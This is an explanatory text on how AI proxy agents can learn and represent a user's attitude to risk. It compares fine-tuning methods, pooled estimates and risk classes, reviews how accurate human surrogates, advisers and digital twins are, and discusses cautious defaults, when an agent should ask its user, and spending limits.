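Direct preference optimisation adjusts the agent's weights, without a scoring model, to make the preferred option more likely relative to the rejected one. It uses a frozen copy of the original model to limit how far the agent drifts from it.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy choices. They picked six target attitudes, used a formula to generate choices for each, and trained all six models on those choices. The table shows how often the trained models agreed with the target on new questions, averaged over all six. Even the formula can't predict every choice, because the choices include random noise.

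| Target attitude | Copying choices | Direct preference optimisation | The target formula itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, η = 1 | 83.2% | 89.7% | 94.3% |
| Cautious, η = 0.71 | 83.7% | 90.5% | 96.8% |
| Risk-seeking, η = −5 | 87.7% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| Exponential utility, weaker caution | 79.2% | 91.9% | 98.7% |
| Exponential utility, stronger caution | 80.0% | 88.8% | 98.6% |
| Prospect theory | 82.5% | 88.6% | 94.7% |

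Direct preference optimisation did better in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. It also worked reasonably well with four options instead of two, with the trained models matching the target 71% to 94% of the time. But the new attitude mostly applied to finance. On a questionnaire, the trained models differed clearly in financial risk-taking and much less in health, recreation, ethics and social life.

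The targets were formulas, which can be used to answer thousands of questions, but a real user might answer only 50. The developer could fit a formula to those 50 answers and use it to generate the rest of the training data, but the agent would then learn any mistakes in the formula. An agent that agreed with the formula 90% of the time could agree with the user much less often.

Training a separate model for every user is also expensive. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) describes a cheaper method that represents each person as a weighted mix of a few shared scoring functions, so the developer has to estimate only each person's weights.

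Ratings given after the result can also mislead the agent. Suppose Kate approves a gamble with a 60% chance of success, and it fails. If the agent then asks how satisfied she is, she may rate the gamble poorly because she lost. The agent would then learn to be more cautious just because she was unlucky. Asking her before she knows the result avoids this.

### Borrowing from other people's answers

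When a user has given only a few answers, the developer can combine them with data about the population. Suppose η averages 0.4 in the population, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A new user's own answers suggest 1.2, with a standard error of 0.5. If both follow bell curves, the best combined estimate weights each figure by one divided by its squared uncertainty:

combined η = (0.4 / 0.3² + 1.2 / 0.5²) / (1 / 0.3² + 1 / 0.5²) = (4.44 + 4.80) / (11.11 + 4.00) ≈ 0.61

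The user's own answers get about a quarter of the weight in the combined estimate. Only about four people in a thousand in this population would have an η of 1.2 or more, so noise is a more likely explanation for much of the difference between her answers and the average. For an even chance of $150 or $50, the average person's certainty equivalent is about $95. Hers would be $84 based on her answers alone, and is $92 in the combined estimate.

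The more questions she answers, the more her answers influence the combined estimate. If she gives four times as many independent answers, the standard error halves to 0.25. If the estimate from her answers alone is still 1.2, the combined estimate rises to 0.87.

Combining the data also makes the estimate more accurate on average. The typical error is 0.5 with the user's answers alone and about 0.26 with the combined estimate. Using the population average for everyone gives a typical error of 0.3, because that is how much people typically differ from it. A developer who trained an agent only on this user's few answers would therefore do worse than one who ignored them and used the population average.

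The combined estimate is less accurate for unusual people. If this user's η is 1.2, her agent will probably be too bold until it has seen many more of her choices. The estimate also depends on measuring the population well. If the true standard deviation is 0.2 and the rest of the measured spread is noise, the combined estimate should be about 0.51.

### Five classes from one question

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose a simpler system, in which the agent asks its user the general question from the German survey and puts her in one of five classes by her answer. Their example is the decision of how early to arrive for an international flight.

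| Answer | Class | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Default, average aversion | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

For each kind of decision, the developer labels the available actions from extremely safe to extremely risky. The labels could come from experts or from a rule. For example, the safest label might go to the action chosen by planning for the worst 5% of results. The agent then takes actions whose labels match the user's class.

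The agent can later adjust to her behaviour, but only in the area of life where she shows it. If she keeps choosing tight connections, it takes more risk with her travel but not with her investments. This prevents the kind of spillover that prompts caused in the auctions. The disadvantage is that the agent has to learn about each area separately, even though people's answers about different areas are related. If her behaviour is very different from her answer, the agent can also move her to another class.

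The boundaries between classes are a weakness. Someone who answers 3 gets to the airport an hour earlier than someone who answers 4, and people's answers change by more than one point. Suppose the answers follow a bell curve around 5 with a standard deviation of 2.4, and the same person's answers six months apart have a correlation of 0.68, the average that Frey and colleagues found for self-descriptions. Only about 48% of people would then be in the same class both times. Most of the others would move to a neighboring class, which could add an hour's wait at the airport but would rarely cause a missed flight.

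Clatterbuck and colleagues didn't test their prediction that classes might work better than learning alone. The pooling example shows how they could be right, since a crude default can beat a personal estimate based on a few noisy answers. It also suggests that an agent could do better by combining the two kinds of data than by using either alone. The experiments by Wang, Mazyaki, Dhoot and their colleagues don't settle the question, because training or prompting models towards attitudes that the researchers chose doesn't show how well agents match individual people.

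Those experiments are more encouraging for classes than for proxies. Most of the newest models are close to risk-neutral, so a developer can't cover all five classes by picking existing models. But she would have to train only five agents, each towards a fixed target, and she would have as much artificial data as she liked and plenty of time to test them.

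## How closely human and AI proxies match the people they represent

A proxy agent has to match a particular person, whose choices are less consistent than any formula's. Studies of relatives, advisers and strangers handling other people's money give a standard for judging AI agents. These human proxies match the people they represent less closely than most people would expect.

### Four measures of fit

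The simplest measure is the share of new decisions in which the proxy picks what the person picks. The decisions have to be new because an agent can match the ones it learned from by repeating them.

People don't always make the same choice twice, so researchers often divide the proxy's score by the person's own consistency. If an agent matches 68% of a user's choices, and she makes the same choice 80% of the time when asked again, the ratio is 85%. The ratio can exceed 100%, which makes it easy to misread. Suppose a traveller chooses between two flights at random, picking the safer one 80% of the time. Her choices on two occasions will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An agent that always books the safer flight will match her 80% of the time, so its ratio is about 118%.

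For gambles, researchers can also measure the error in the certainty equivalent. The injured cyclist's is $60,000, so if her agent puts it at $66,000, the error is $6,000. The error does no harm if the insurer offers $50,000 or $80,000, because she and the agent would give the same answer. If the insurer offers $63,000, the agent refuses, and she goes to a trial that she values at $60,000. This mismatched choice loses her $3,000 by her own valuation.

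Loss is the measure a user should care about most, but researchers rarely report it. Agents can rank differently by loss than by agreement. An agent that disagrees with its user on three of ten purchases and costs her $5 each time does less harm than one that disagrees on only one and costs her $2,000.

### Matching the average and missing the person

A proxy can match the average of a population while being wrong about most of the people who differ from it. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a study that asked 200 patients what they would want in four hypothetical strokes, and asked each patient's surrogate, the person who would decide for them, to predict the answer. The choices involved tPA, a drug that dissolves clots. The last column of the table gives the score for always predicting the majority's answer, without knowing anything about the individual.

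| Choice | Patients who said yes | Surrogates who predicted yes | Correct predictions | Always predicting the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tPA instead of no treatment | 97.5% | 97.5% | 96% | 97.5% |
| A clot-removal procedure instead of tPA | 9.5% | 5.5% | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard trial instead of tPA | 21.5% | 13.5% | 74% | 78.5% |
| Joining an adaptive trial instead of tPA | 58% | 50% | 49% | 58% |

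The surrogates' average answer was within eight points of the patients' average on each of the four questions. But their predictions for individual patients would have been more accurate on all four if they had ignored what they knew about the patient. Only five patients would have refused tPA in the first scenario, and the surrogates predicted one of those refusals.

Kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is the agreement beyond what chance would produce, divided by the most that was possible:

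kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the first scenario, chance agreement was about 95%, so 96% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.18. In the last scenario, kappa was −0.02, which is slightly worse than chance. A developer could likewise report that an agent matched its users 96% of the time when it did little or no better than chance, especially if most of the test choices were easy.

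### Relatives who decide for patients

The best-known figure for surrogates comes from a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues, which found that they predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the review pooled 16 studies, in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 paired answers about 151 imagined scenarios. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those assigned by law.

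Later work hasn't changed the figure much. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* collects studies of dementia and other conditions that impair thinking, and finds a median agreement of 71%. Half of the results lie between 64% and 75%, and the full range is 33% to 100%.

Evidence is mixed on whether discussing the patient's wishes beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. The 2006 review found no significant improvement. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and in a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. *I Wish I Knew* suggests that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, in which case surrogates become more confident but not more accurate.

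Some of the mismatch comes from surrogates using a different standard rather than guessing badly. In one recent study, 78% of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. They were applying something like a best-interests standard, so they will score worse on a test of substituted judgment even when they know what the patient would say.

Patients' preferences also change, and for about 30% of patients the changes are hard to predict, according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*. That figure counts patients rather than answers, so it can't be used to adjust the relatives' 68% score upward. But because of these changes, no proxy, human or AI, could stay 100% accurate for long.

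### Taking risks for other people

Medical surrogates have to predict how someone feels about breathing machines and disability as well as risk. Experiments with gambles come closer to isolating risk, but most compare what people choose for others with what they choose for themselves, not with what the others want.

*Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. On average, people took about as much risk for others as for themselves, but the difference varied with the kind of decision and how researchers described it. People were more cautious for others than for themselves in medical decisions, but less cautious in decisions about relationships.

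People can take more or less risk for others than for themselves even when the average difference is zero. *Risk taking on behalf of others* describes an experiment in which people made three decisions both with their own money and with somebody else's. About a third took more risk for the other person and about a third took less. But only 3% shifted in the same direction on all three decisions, so there were very few people who were consistently more cautious or consistently bolder for others for a client to choose or avoid.

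Polman and Wu's meta-analysis, *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), covers similar experiments, only some of which found that people make bolder choices for others. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* quotes its most important finding for proxies, that people's predictions of what others would choose are "relatively unrelated to decisions they make for others". Someone may know that her brother would take a gamble and still decline it for him. A test of prediction is therefore weak evidence of how a human representative will act. The same could be true of an AI agent, because in most tests the model only predicts a person's answer and doesn't make a decision for them.

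### How much of a client's risk comes from the adviser

Financial advisers make recommendations about real money, and their firms record each client's risk tolerance. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) used records from four large financial institutions to study more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients. It measured how much of each portfolio was in shares and examined what explained the differences between clients.

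The share of a client's portfolio held in risky assets rose with risk tolerance, from about 40% for the least tolerant clients to about 80% for the most tolerant. But risk tolerance, age, income, occupation and all other recorded client characteristics together explained only 13% of the variation in that share. Adding the adviser's identity raised the figure to 32%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed a client's risky share by 20 percentage points, half the difference between the least and most risk-tolerant clients.

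Foerster and colleagues studied clients who changed advisers, because bold clients may seek out bold advisers. This let them allow for any lasting client trait, recorded or not. Client traits explained 30% of the variation in how much risk clients took, and adding the adviser raised the figure to 45%. Among advisers who kept their own investments at the firm, the risk an adviser took personally was the best predictor of the risk their clients took.

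These percentages don't translate into a match rate. Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise in the questionnaires, and some may reflect facts about clients that advisers knew but the firms didn't record. Even so, advisers asked their clients about risk and then largely substituted their own attitudes. An AI agent could fail in the same way if the underlying model's attitude to risk outweighed what the user told it.

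### Simulated people and digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that uses information about one person to answer questions as that person would. In 2024, a Stanford-led group built digital twins of more than 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the twins matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers when asked again.

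Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) have since updated the work with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They gave the model different amounts of information about 1,052 adults and asked it to predict each person's survey answers and choices in five economic games played for money. In the games column of the table, 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the largest possible error.

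| Basis of the prediction | Agreement on the survey | Divided by retest agreement | Average error in the games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, or average choice | 59.3% | 75% | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 0.21 |

Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%, so a score of 92% is less close to a perfect copy than it sounds. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency the model closes. It closes about two thirds of the gap on the survey, which is a good result, but none of it on the games, even with two hours of conversation and a long questionnaire to draw on.

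The games involved sharing money, trusting a stranger and contributing to a common fund, so they tested generosity and trust more than attitude to risk. The simulations' choices were closer than people's to those that earn the most money, a tendency Park and colleagues call hyper-rationality. Training an open model on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24, but the model gave nearly everyone the same answer. The surrogates had the same problem, though here ignoring individual differences improved the score.

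Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, using participants from *Twin-2K-500* (2025) who had already answered more than 500 questions, including 34 about economic preferences. Earlier tests with that dataset had looked promising. Twins scored 72% on questions held back from them, which is 88% of the 81.72% that people scored when retested. Peng and colleagues gave 1,784 of the participants and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, with GPT-4.1 as the main model for the twins.

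Each of the twins' answers was scored by how close it came to the person's own. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 would score 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, while the same model with no information about the person scored 0.734 and random answers scored 0.629. Giving the model all of the person's earlier answers in addition to a few demographic facts raised the score by only 0.002.

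The twins do slightly better when measured by correlation. Across people, their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real ones, compared with 0.15 for demographic facts alone and 0.08 for no information. The two measures can give different results because correlation only requires the twins to put people in the right order. If two people answer 2 and 4, twins that answer 3 and 3 are each one point out. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are also each one point out, but they correctly show that the second person's answer is higher. An agent that decides how much of someone's savings to invest needs to know how much risk she will accept, not only that she is bolder than her neighbour.

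The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to the uninformed model's (a distance of 0.175) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). The Canadian advisers showed a similar pattern. Opus 5.5 did better, at least on survey questions. Given interview and survey data, it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with its own uninformed answers 64% of the time.

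Neither project tested the twins on a battery of gambles. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) used lottery choices but left calibrating the models to individual respondents for future research. Both projects found that the twins were hyper-rational, which suggests they would match people poorly on lotteries, because a model biased towards textbook rationality would fail to reproduce the Allais choices and similar habits.

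### AI predictors of patients' wishes

Researchers proposed using software to replace or assist medical surrogates before modern language models existed. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the patient preference predictor to 2007 and to a detailed 2014 proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler. They wanted to survey many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment wishes, then use the patterns to estimate what an unconscious patient would choose. A later version would train a language model on the patient's emails, messages and other records.

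*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that research has yet to show whether AI predicts patients' preferences better or worse than surrogates do. It also says surrogates are no more reliable than chance, which fits the stroke study but is hard to reconcile with the wider figure of 68%. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends personalised predictors partly because relatives are often inaccurate and find the task very stressful. A predictor could relieve some of that stress even if it were only as accurate as relatives.

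In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that doctors don't need a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) when a patient's records contain real evidence of what she wanted, because they can read that evidence themselves, with more context than a model would preserve. Without such evidence, the paper argues, the model will produce a plausible answer based on people like her.

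The dilemma leaves out evidence that is relevant but indirect. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews contained an explicit answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Somebody who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. A model can make thousands of such inferences, which no doctor or relative has time to do. But the same interviews didn't help at all with the economic games, so Marchegiani's worry may be justified for attitudes to risk. An agent that reads its user's inbox may conclude that she is "moderately cautious" only because most people are.

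### Agents with risk personas

A developer can also describe a user's attitude to risk in a short persona and see how the agent behaves. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* found that agents without personas varied less than people do. The study then gave 800 agents running on Llama-3.3-70B a cautious, neutral or bold persona. The foraging game has nine locations, numbered in order of increasing reward and danger. The 764 human players chose an average location of 4.94, with a standard deviation of 1.36. The cautious agents averaged 3.11 and the bold ones 7.18.

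The agents' behaviour followed their persona labels but was too extreme. If people's averages follow a bell curve, the typical bold agent took more risk than about 95% of the human players, and the typical cautious agent took less risk than about 91% of them. Neither would represent a somewhat adventurous user well.

The agents then played in pairs, with the midpoint of their choices determining the result for both. Like people, they moved towards their partners, but the more cautious agent moved further, whereas among people the bolder partner did. The agents also showed no detectable response to what their partner had just done, although people did respond. A cautious user whose agent negotiates with a bolder one could therefore end up exposed to risks she would have talked the other person out of. However, the experiment compared agents and people only as groups. No agent represented a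 particular human player, and no player stood to gain or lose from what the agents did.

### Agents that act on a person's instructions

A few recent experiments let agents make choices that affected the people they represented. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded real goods for them without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees exchanged the items afterwards, and one man received a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

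Some employees asked their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be friendly. A low offer risks losing the deal, so these instructions partly concern risk. The instructions made no significant difference to how often items sold, or to prices once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices.

Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, found almost the opposite of Anthropic's experiment. Their participants wrote instructions for agents that bargained over a used Toyota, with $4,000 to divide between buyer and seller. eLLMo, an AI company, gives the sample as 299 people, with 304 others negotiating in person for comparison. The content of the instructions explained about 63% of the variation in results, while changing the model made little difference. The findings may differ because Imas and colleagues asked for a full strategy and let people test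 it as often as they liked, whereas Anthropic's volunteers gave an interviewer a few remarks.

Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no direct access to those characteristics. Imas and colleagues attribute part of this to "machine fluency", the skill of telling an agent what you want. They designed the task to give everyone the same goal, a larger share of the $4,000, and argue that differences in risk aversion shouldn't show up. But an agent that holds out for a better price risks getting no deal and no bonus, so a cautious person could sensibly tell their agent to settle for less. The experiment can't distinguish people who gave cautious instructions on purpose from people who did so because they wrote them badly.

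Only one of these studies had agents make choices about risk on a person's behalf and compared those choices with the person's own. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then to write instructions for an agent that would face similar pairs. They gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 each participant's 13 choices and another copy the participant's instructions. Each participant then chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the agents. An agent's choice had a three-in-four chance of determining the participant's bonus.

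The agent given a person's past choices matched 74% of their new ones, and the agent given their instructions matched 71%. The difference is less than half a choice out of 13, but it is statistically significant, and the results were similar with GPT-5.4. Two past choices were as useful as the average set of instructions. Instructions written by an AI did about as well as the past choices, so written instructions can work, but people found it hard to describe how they decide, especially those who often made Allais-type choices. Ellis and Huang also excluded six people whose instructions were useless, such as one who wrote "select A", and a real product would have to serve such people too.

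Two of the 13 questions were easy, because one lottery was either plainly better or had a much higher average payoff. An agent that got both right and guessed on the rest would score about 58%, compared with the 74% reported. The new lotteries were also close variants of the old ones, which favours an agent that learns from choices. People's descriptions of their own attitude to risk are only weakly related to the gambles they choose, so the agent might learn very little from the 13 lottery questions about how its user books flights.

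The table separates studies in which the representative's decisions affected the person from those that only tested prediction.

| Study | Represented people | Did the decisions affect them? | Compared with the same person's choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* | 200 patients | No | Yes |
| Foerster and colleagues | 800,000 investors | Yes, their savings | No, with their recorded traits |
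| Park and colleagues | 1,052 adults | No | Yes |
| Peng and colleagues | 1,784 adults | No | Yes |
| *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* | None; 764 people for comparison | No | No |
| Anthropic | 69 employees | Yes, goods and up to about $100 each | No, with their satisfaction |
| Imas and colleagues | 299 adults | Yes, a bonus of up to $4 | No |
| Ellis and Huang | 267 adults | Yes, a bonus of a few dollars | Yes |

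Ellis and Huang also let participants choose which of the two agents would act for them. The agent that saw their choices was the better match for about half of them, the agent that read their instructions was better for a quarter, and the two did equally well for the remaining quarter. Participants usually picked the agent they expected to do better, but they picked the one that did better no more often than chance.

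Anthropic's employees also failed to notice when a weaker model got them worse deals. In trial runs of the market, which led to no real exchanges, the company secretly gave some of them Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that chance alone would often produce. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people who bargained in groups of three preferred an AI that advised them, although groups gained most when they could let an AI bargain for them.

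A user's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an agent takes risks as she would. A developer can check more directly by keeping some of the user's decisions out of the agent's training data and asking the agent to predict them, as Ellis and Huang did. The developer also needs to compare the agent's score with that of a baseline that always picks the most popular choice.

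## Acting on an uncertain estimate: defaults, questions and limits

In Ellis and Huang's experiment, agents that had seen 13 of a person's choices still got about one in four new choices wrong. A personal agent will therefore often have to act on a rough estimate of its user's attitude to risk. It can fall back on a default or stop and ask her, and its developer can limit the damage from a wrong guess.

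### Assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends a default that she calls the Risk Principle. Under this principle, someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. The principle combines two of the views in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, deferring to the person's attitude when it is known and applying an outside standard when it isn't.

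Buchak treats caution as the default when choosing risks for other people, so departing from it requires a good reason. Her example is a carpool driver who discovers that the seat belts in the back don't work. He needs everyone's permission to drive them in that car, but he can fix the belts and turn up late without asking, even if all his passengers would rather have taken the ride. Buchak contrasts this with buying ice cream for a friend whose tastes you don't know, where even the flimsiest evidence is enough to pick chocolate or vanilla because neither is the default.

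Buchak suggests that someone could reasonably care about the worse half of the possible results five times as much as the better half, but not much more than that. She calls this limit very speculative. On this view, caring only about the very worst result would be unreasonable. In her formula, the limit corresponds to an r(0.5) of 1/6, or a k of about 2.6.

This setting is very cautious. It values the coin bet that wins $200 or loses $100 at −$50. It values the injured cyclist's even chance of $150,000 at $25,000, so an agent with no information about her would accept $30,000, half of what she wanted. A person with a k of 2.6 would make seven safe choices on Holt and Laury's list. At low stakes, 83% of their subjects made fewer than seven, and 61% did when the real payoffs were 20 times higher. Buchak accepts that her limit is far more cautious than most people.

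### Objections to the cautious default

Buchak admits that she can't explain why people are entitled to complain about a bold choice that leaves them badly off, but not about a timid one that makes them miss a large gain. She relies on the fact that we seem to treat the two complaints differently in practice.

Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that an agent should be cautious by default. If a financial planner is more cautious than his client, the client loses a chance of future income, which is worth as much to her as the income she already has. They compare choosing a default to choosing between two tuberculosis tests. One test misses 10% of infections and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, while the other misses 1% and wrongly flags 10%. You can't choose between them without deciding which mistake is worse. Assuming that a loss is worse than an equal missed gain is already risk-averse,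 so they think a developer who picks the cautious default is applying its own attitude to risk.

The carpool example is also weaker evidence for extreme caution than it looks, because even a risk-neutral driver would probably fix the seat belts. A crash without them can kill someone, while a late pickup means a few minutes' wait. A pension is a better test because the possible gains and losses are of similar size, and the cautious default is much less attractive in that case.

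Buchak's (2026) comparison with dividing benefits among several people may supply the missing explanation, but her views on distribution also have critics. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) rejects her assumption that people agreeing on the rules of a society should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it.

A developer might prefer to assume that a new user has an average attitude to risk. Buchak isn't sure whether this is justified, but she says her principle can allow for it, because if facts about a group really tell you what a member would want, you know enough to leave the default. She doesn't settle whether leaving the default requires knowledge, consent or merely sufficient evidence. Deciding when to leave it is most of the problem for an agent, because its evidence builds up gradually, but under the principle it must switch at some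 point from a k of 2.6 to whatever the evidence suggests.

Hecht argues that a bold choice for someone else is easier to justify when that person is vulnerable and all their options are bad. Suppose a tenant will be evicted unless she has $1,000 by Friday, and her agent is selling her camera. A shop offers $600. An auction has a 40% chance of bringing $1,000 and otherwise brings $300, for an average of $580. Selling to the shop guarantees eviction. Much of the reason to choose the auction is how much the last $400 is worth to her, since it would keep her in her home. Hecht's claim also covers some gambles that are worse on average even after we count everything the person values. Hecht says the difficulty is finding a justification that the tenant could accept even if the gamble failed.

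Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, instead targets Buchak's extension of her principle to groups, especially the future people whom climate policy will affect. Mogensen describes two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, whose winnings depend on which of 100 tickets comes up. The table gives the winnings in millions of dollars.

| Ticket | Gamble E: Afryea | Gamble E: Beom-seok | Gamble F: Afryea | Gamble F: Beom-seok |
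|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 90–99 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both people make the usual Allais choices, as someone with a k of 3 would, so both prefer F. It gives Afryea a certain $1 million, and it gives Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million, which he prefers to an 11% chance of $1 million. But their combined winnings are the same under E and F whichever ticket comes up. Anyone who looked only at the total would be indifferent between E and F, however cautious she was, and might pick E, which neither of them wants.

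Mogensen concludes that respecting people's attitudes to risk means valuing each gamble for each person before combining the results. An agent that manages a couple's money should therefore work out what a gamble is worth to each of them, instead of looking only at the joint balance. The method fails for future people, because a gamble has no definite value for someone who might never be born. Neither point counts against a cautious default for one existing user.

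### When to ask

An agent can often ask its user instead of relying on a default. Suppose it can accept the coin bet for her. It estimates a 60% chance that she is risk-neutral, which would make the bet worth $50 to her, and a 40% chance that she is risk-averse with a k of 2, which would make it worth −$25.

| What the agent does | If she is risk-neutral (60%) | If she is risk-averse (40%) | Average |
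|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts without asking | $50 | −$25 | $20 |
| Refuses without asking | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Asks and follows her answer | $50 | $0 | $30 |

Asking is worth $10 more than accepting, so the agent should ask if she would pay less than $10 to avoid the interruption. If it can't ask, accepting is better on average, but under Buchak's principle it would refuse.

The calculation assumes that the values are comparable sums of money, so that $25 lost by a cautious user counts as much as $25 gained by a risk-neutral one. It also applies risk neutrality to the agent's own uncertainty. A developer who applied a k of 2 to that uncertainty would value accepting at $2 and asking at $18, and would pay up to $16 for the answer.

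The value of a question depends on how unsure the agent is. If it were 90% confident she was risk-neutral, asking would be worth only $2.50. Asking is worth the most, about $16.70, when the agent sees a two-thirds chance she is risk-averse, because accepting and refusing are then equally good.

Asking is less valuable if the user answers carelessly. If her answer matches her attitude only 85% of the time, the average value of asking falls from $30 to $24, just $4 more than accepting. Interrupting her may therefore not be worthwhile if she answers a notification in a hurry, though it might be if she has time to think.

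Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes a simpler trigger. The system sorts requests into 30 types and looks up how often people comparing two models' answers to that type of request rated them a tie. If ties are common, the system takes a precaution, such as asking a clarifying question or having another model check the work. Otherwise it goes ahead. This is easy to build, but it ignores the stakes and how the user feels about losing money. The tie rate would be the same for a $50 purchase and a $50,000 one.

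Waiting for an answer can also be risky. If a landlord wants a decision in ten minutes and the user is asleep, the agent has to decide without her. If the landlord accepts a refundable deposit, paying one would be the best choice, because it keeps the flat available without committing her to it.

### Who sets the attitude, and within what limits

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe seven arrangements, from complete deference to one fixed attitude. The arrangements differ in how they treat a new user and a user who wants to gamble everything. In the table, the second user is a gambler who wants to put all her savings into lottery tickets.

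| Arrangement | A new user | The user who wants lottery tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Complete deference | The agent has nothing to copy yet, so it must ask or borrow a default | Buys them |
| Deference with guardrails | The same | Refuses |
| Partly adjustable default | Starts from the default, for example risk neutrality | Becomes somewhat bolder, up to a limit |
| Demographic group | Uses the attitude common in her group | Ignores her wish |
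| Menu of fixed attitudes | She picks one | Offers the boldest version on the menu |
| Fixed attitude for each context | Uses the setting for savings, perhaps a stricter one for large sums | Ignores her wish |
| One fixed attitude | Uses it | Ignores her wish |

An uncertain estimate is most dangerous when the agent defers to it completely, because nothing limits the effect of a mistake. If the agent wrongly concludes that a cautious woman loves long odds, it will buy her lottery tickets. Guardrails protect her from this error, and they also protect bold users from their own appetite for risk.

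The main argument for barring reckless settings is that a developer owes its users reasonable care. Clatterbuck and colleagues call a driver reckless if he knows that his brakes are bad, and negligent if he never has them checked. A company would resemble the reckless driver if it sold an agent after seeing in tests that the agent usually lost all of a client's money. The company could also face legal liability.

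However, a well-informed user who picks a bold setting takes on some of the responsibility, and stopping her is paternalistic. Mogensen suggests that overriding someone's attitude to risk is even harder to justify if you don't think you know better than she does. It is also hard to say where recklessness begins. Driving 30 miles an hour over the limit is clearly reckless, but 15 over is debatable.

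Buchak's career example suggests a narrow role for guardrails. In it, someone values success as a musician at 10, success as a lawyer at 1 and failure at 0, and is almost certain to succeed in law. Buchak thinks it would be unreasonable to choose law if music had a 98% chance of success, or to choose music if it had a 0.1% chance. At 10%, either choice is reasonable. A developer who followed this would block only extreme caution and extreme risk-taking, and leave the wide range between them to the user.

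But limits on an agent's attitude to risk don't prevent ruin. Suppose a user has $100,000 and each dollar matters equally to her. An agent set to risk neutrality, which hardly anyone would ban as reckless, would stake all of it on a 51% chance of doubling it, because the average result is $102,000. She would have a 49% chance of losing everything. A rule that the agent may never risk more than 5% of her savings at once would limit her loss on this bet to $5,000, whatever attitude the agent had learned.

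### Permissions, spending caps and approvals

A spending cap is a simple way to decide when the agent must ask. In the coin-bet example, a question was worth $10 when the user could lose $100. If the odds and the agent's beliefs stay the same, the question's value rises in proportion to the stakes. If an interruption costs the user $2, the agent should decide alone when she could lose less than $20 and ask when she could lose more. This rule fails for large sums because most people become more cautious as the stakes rise.

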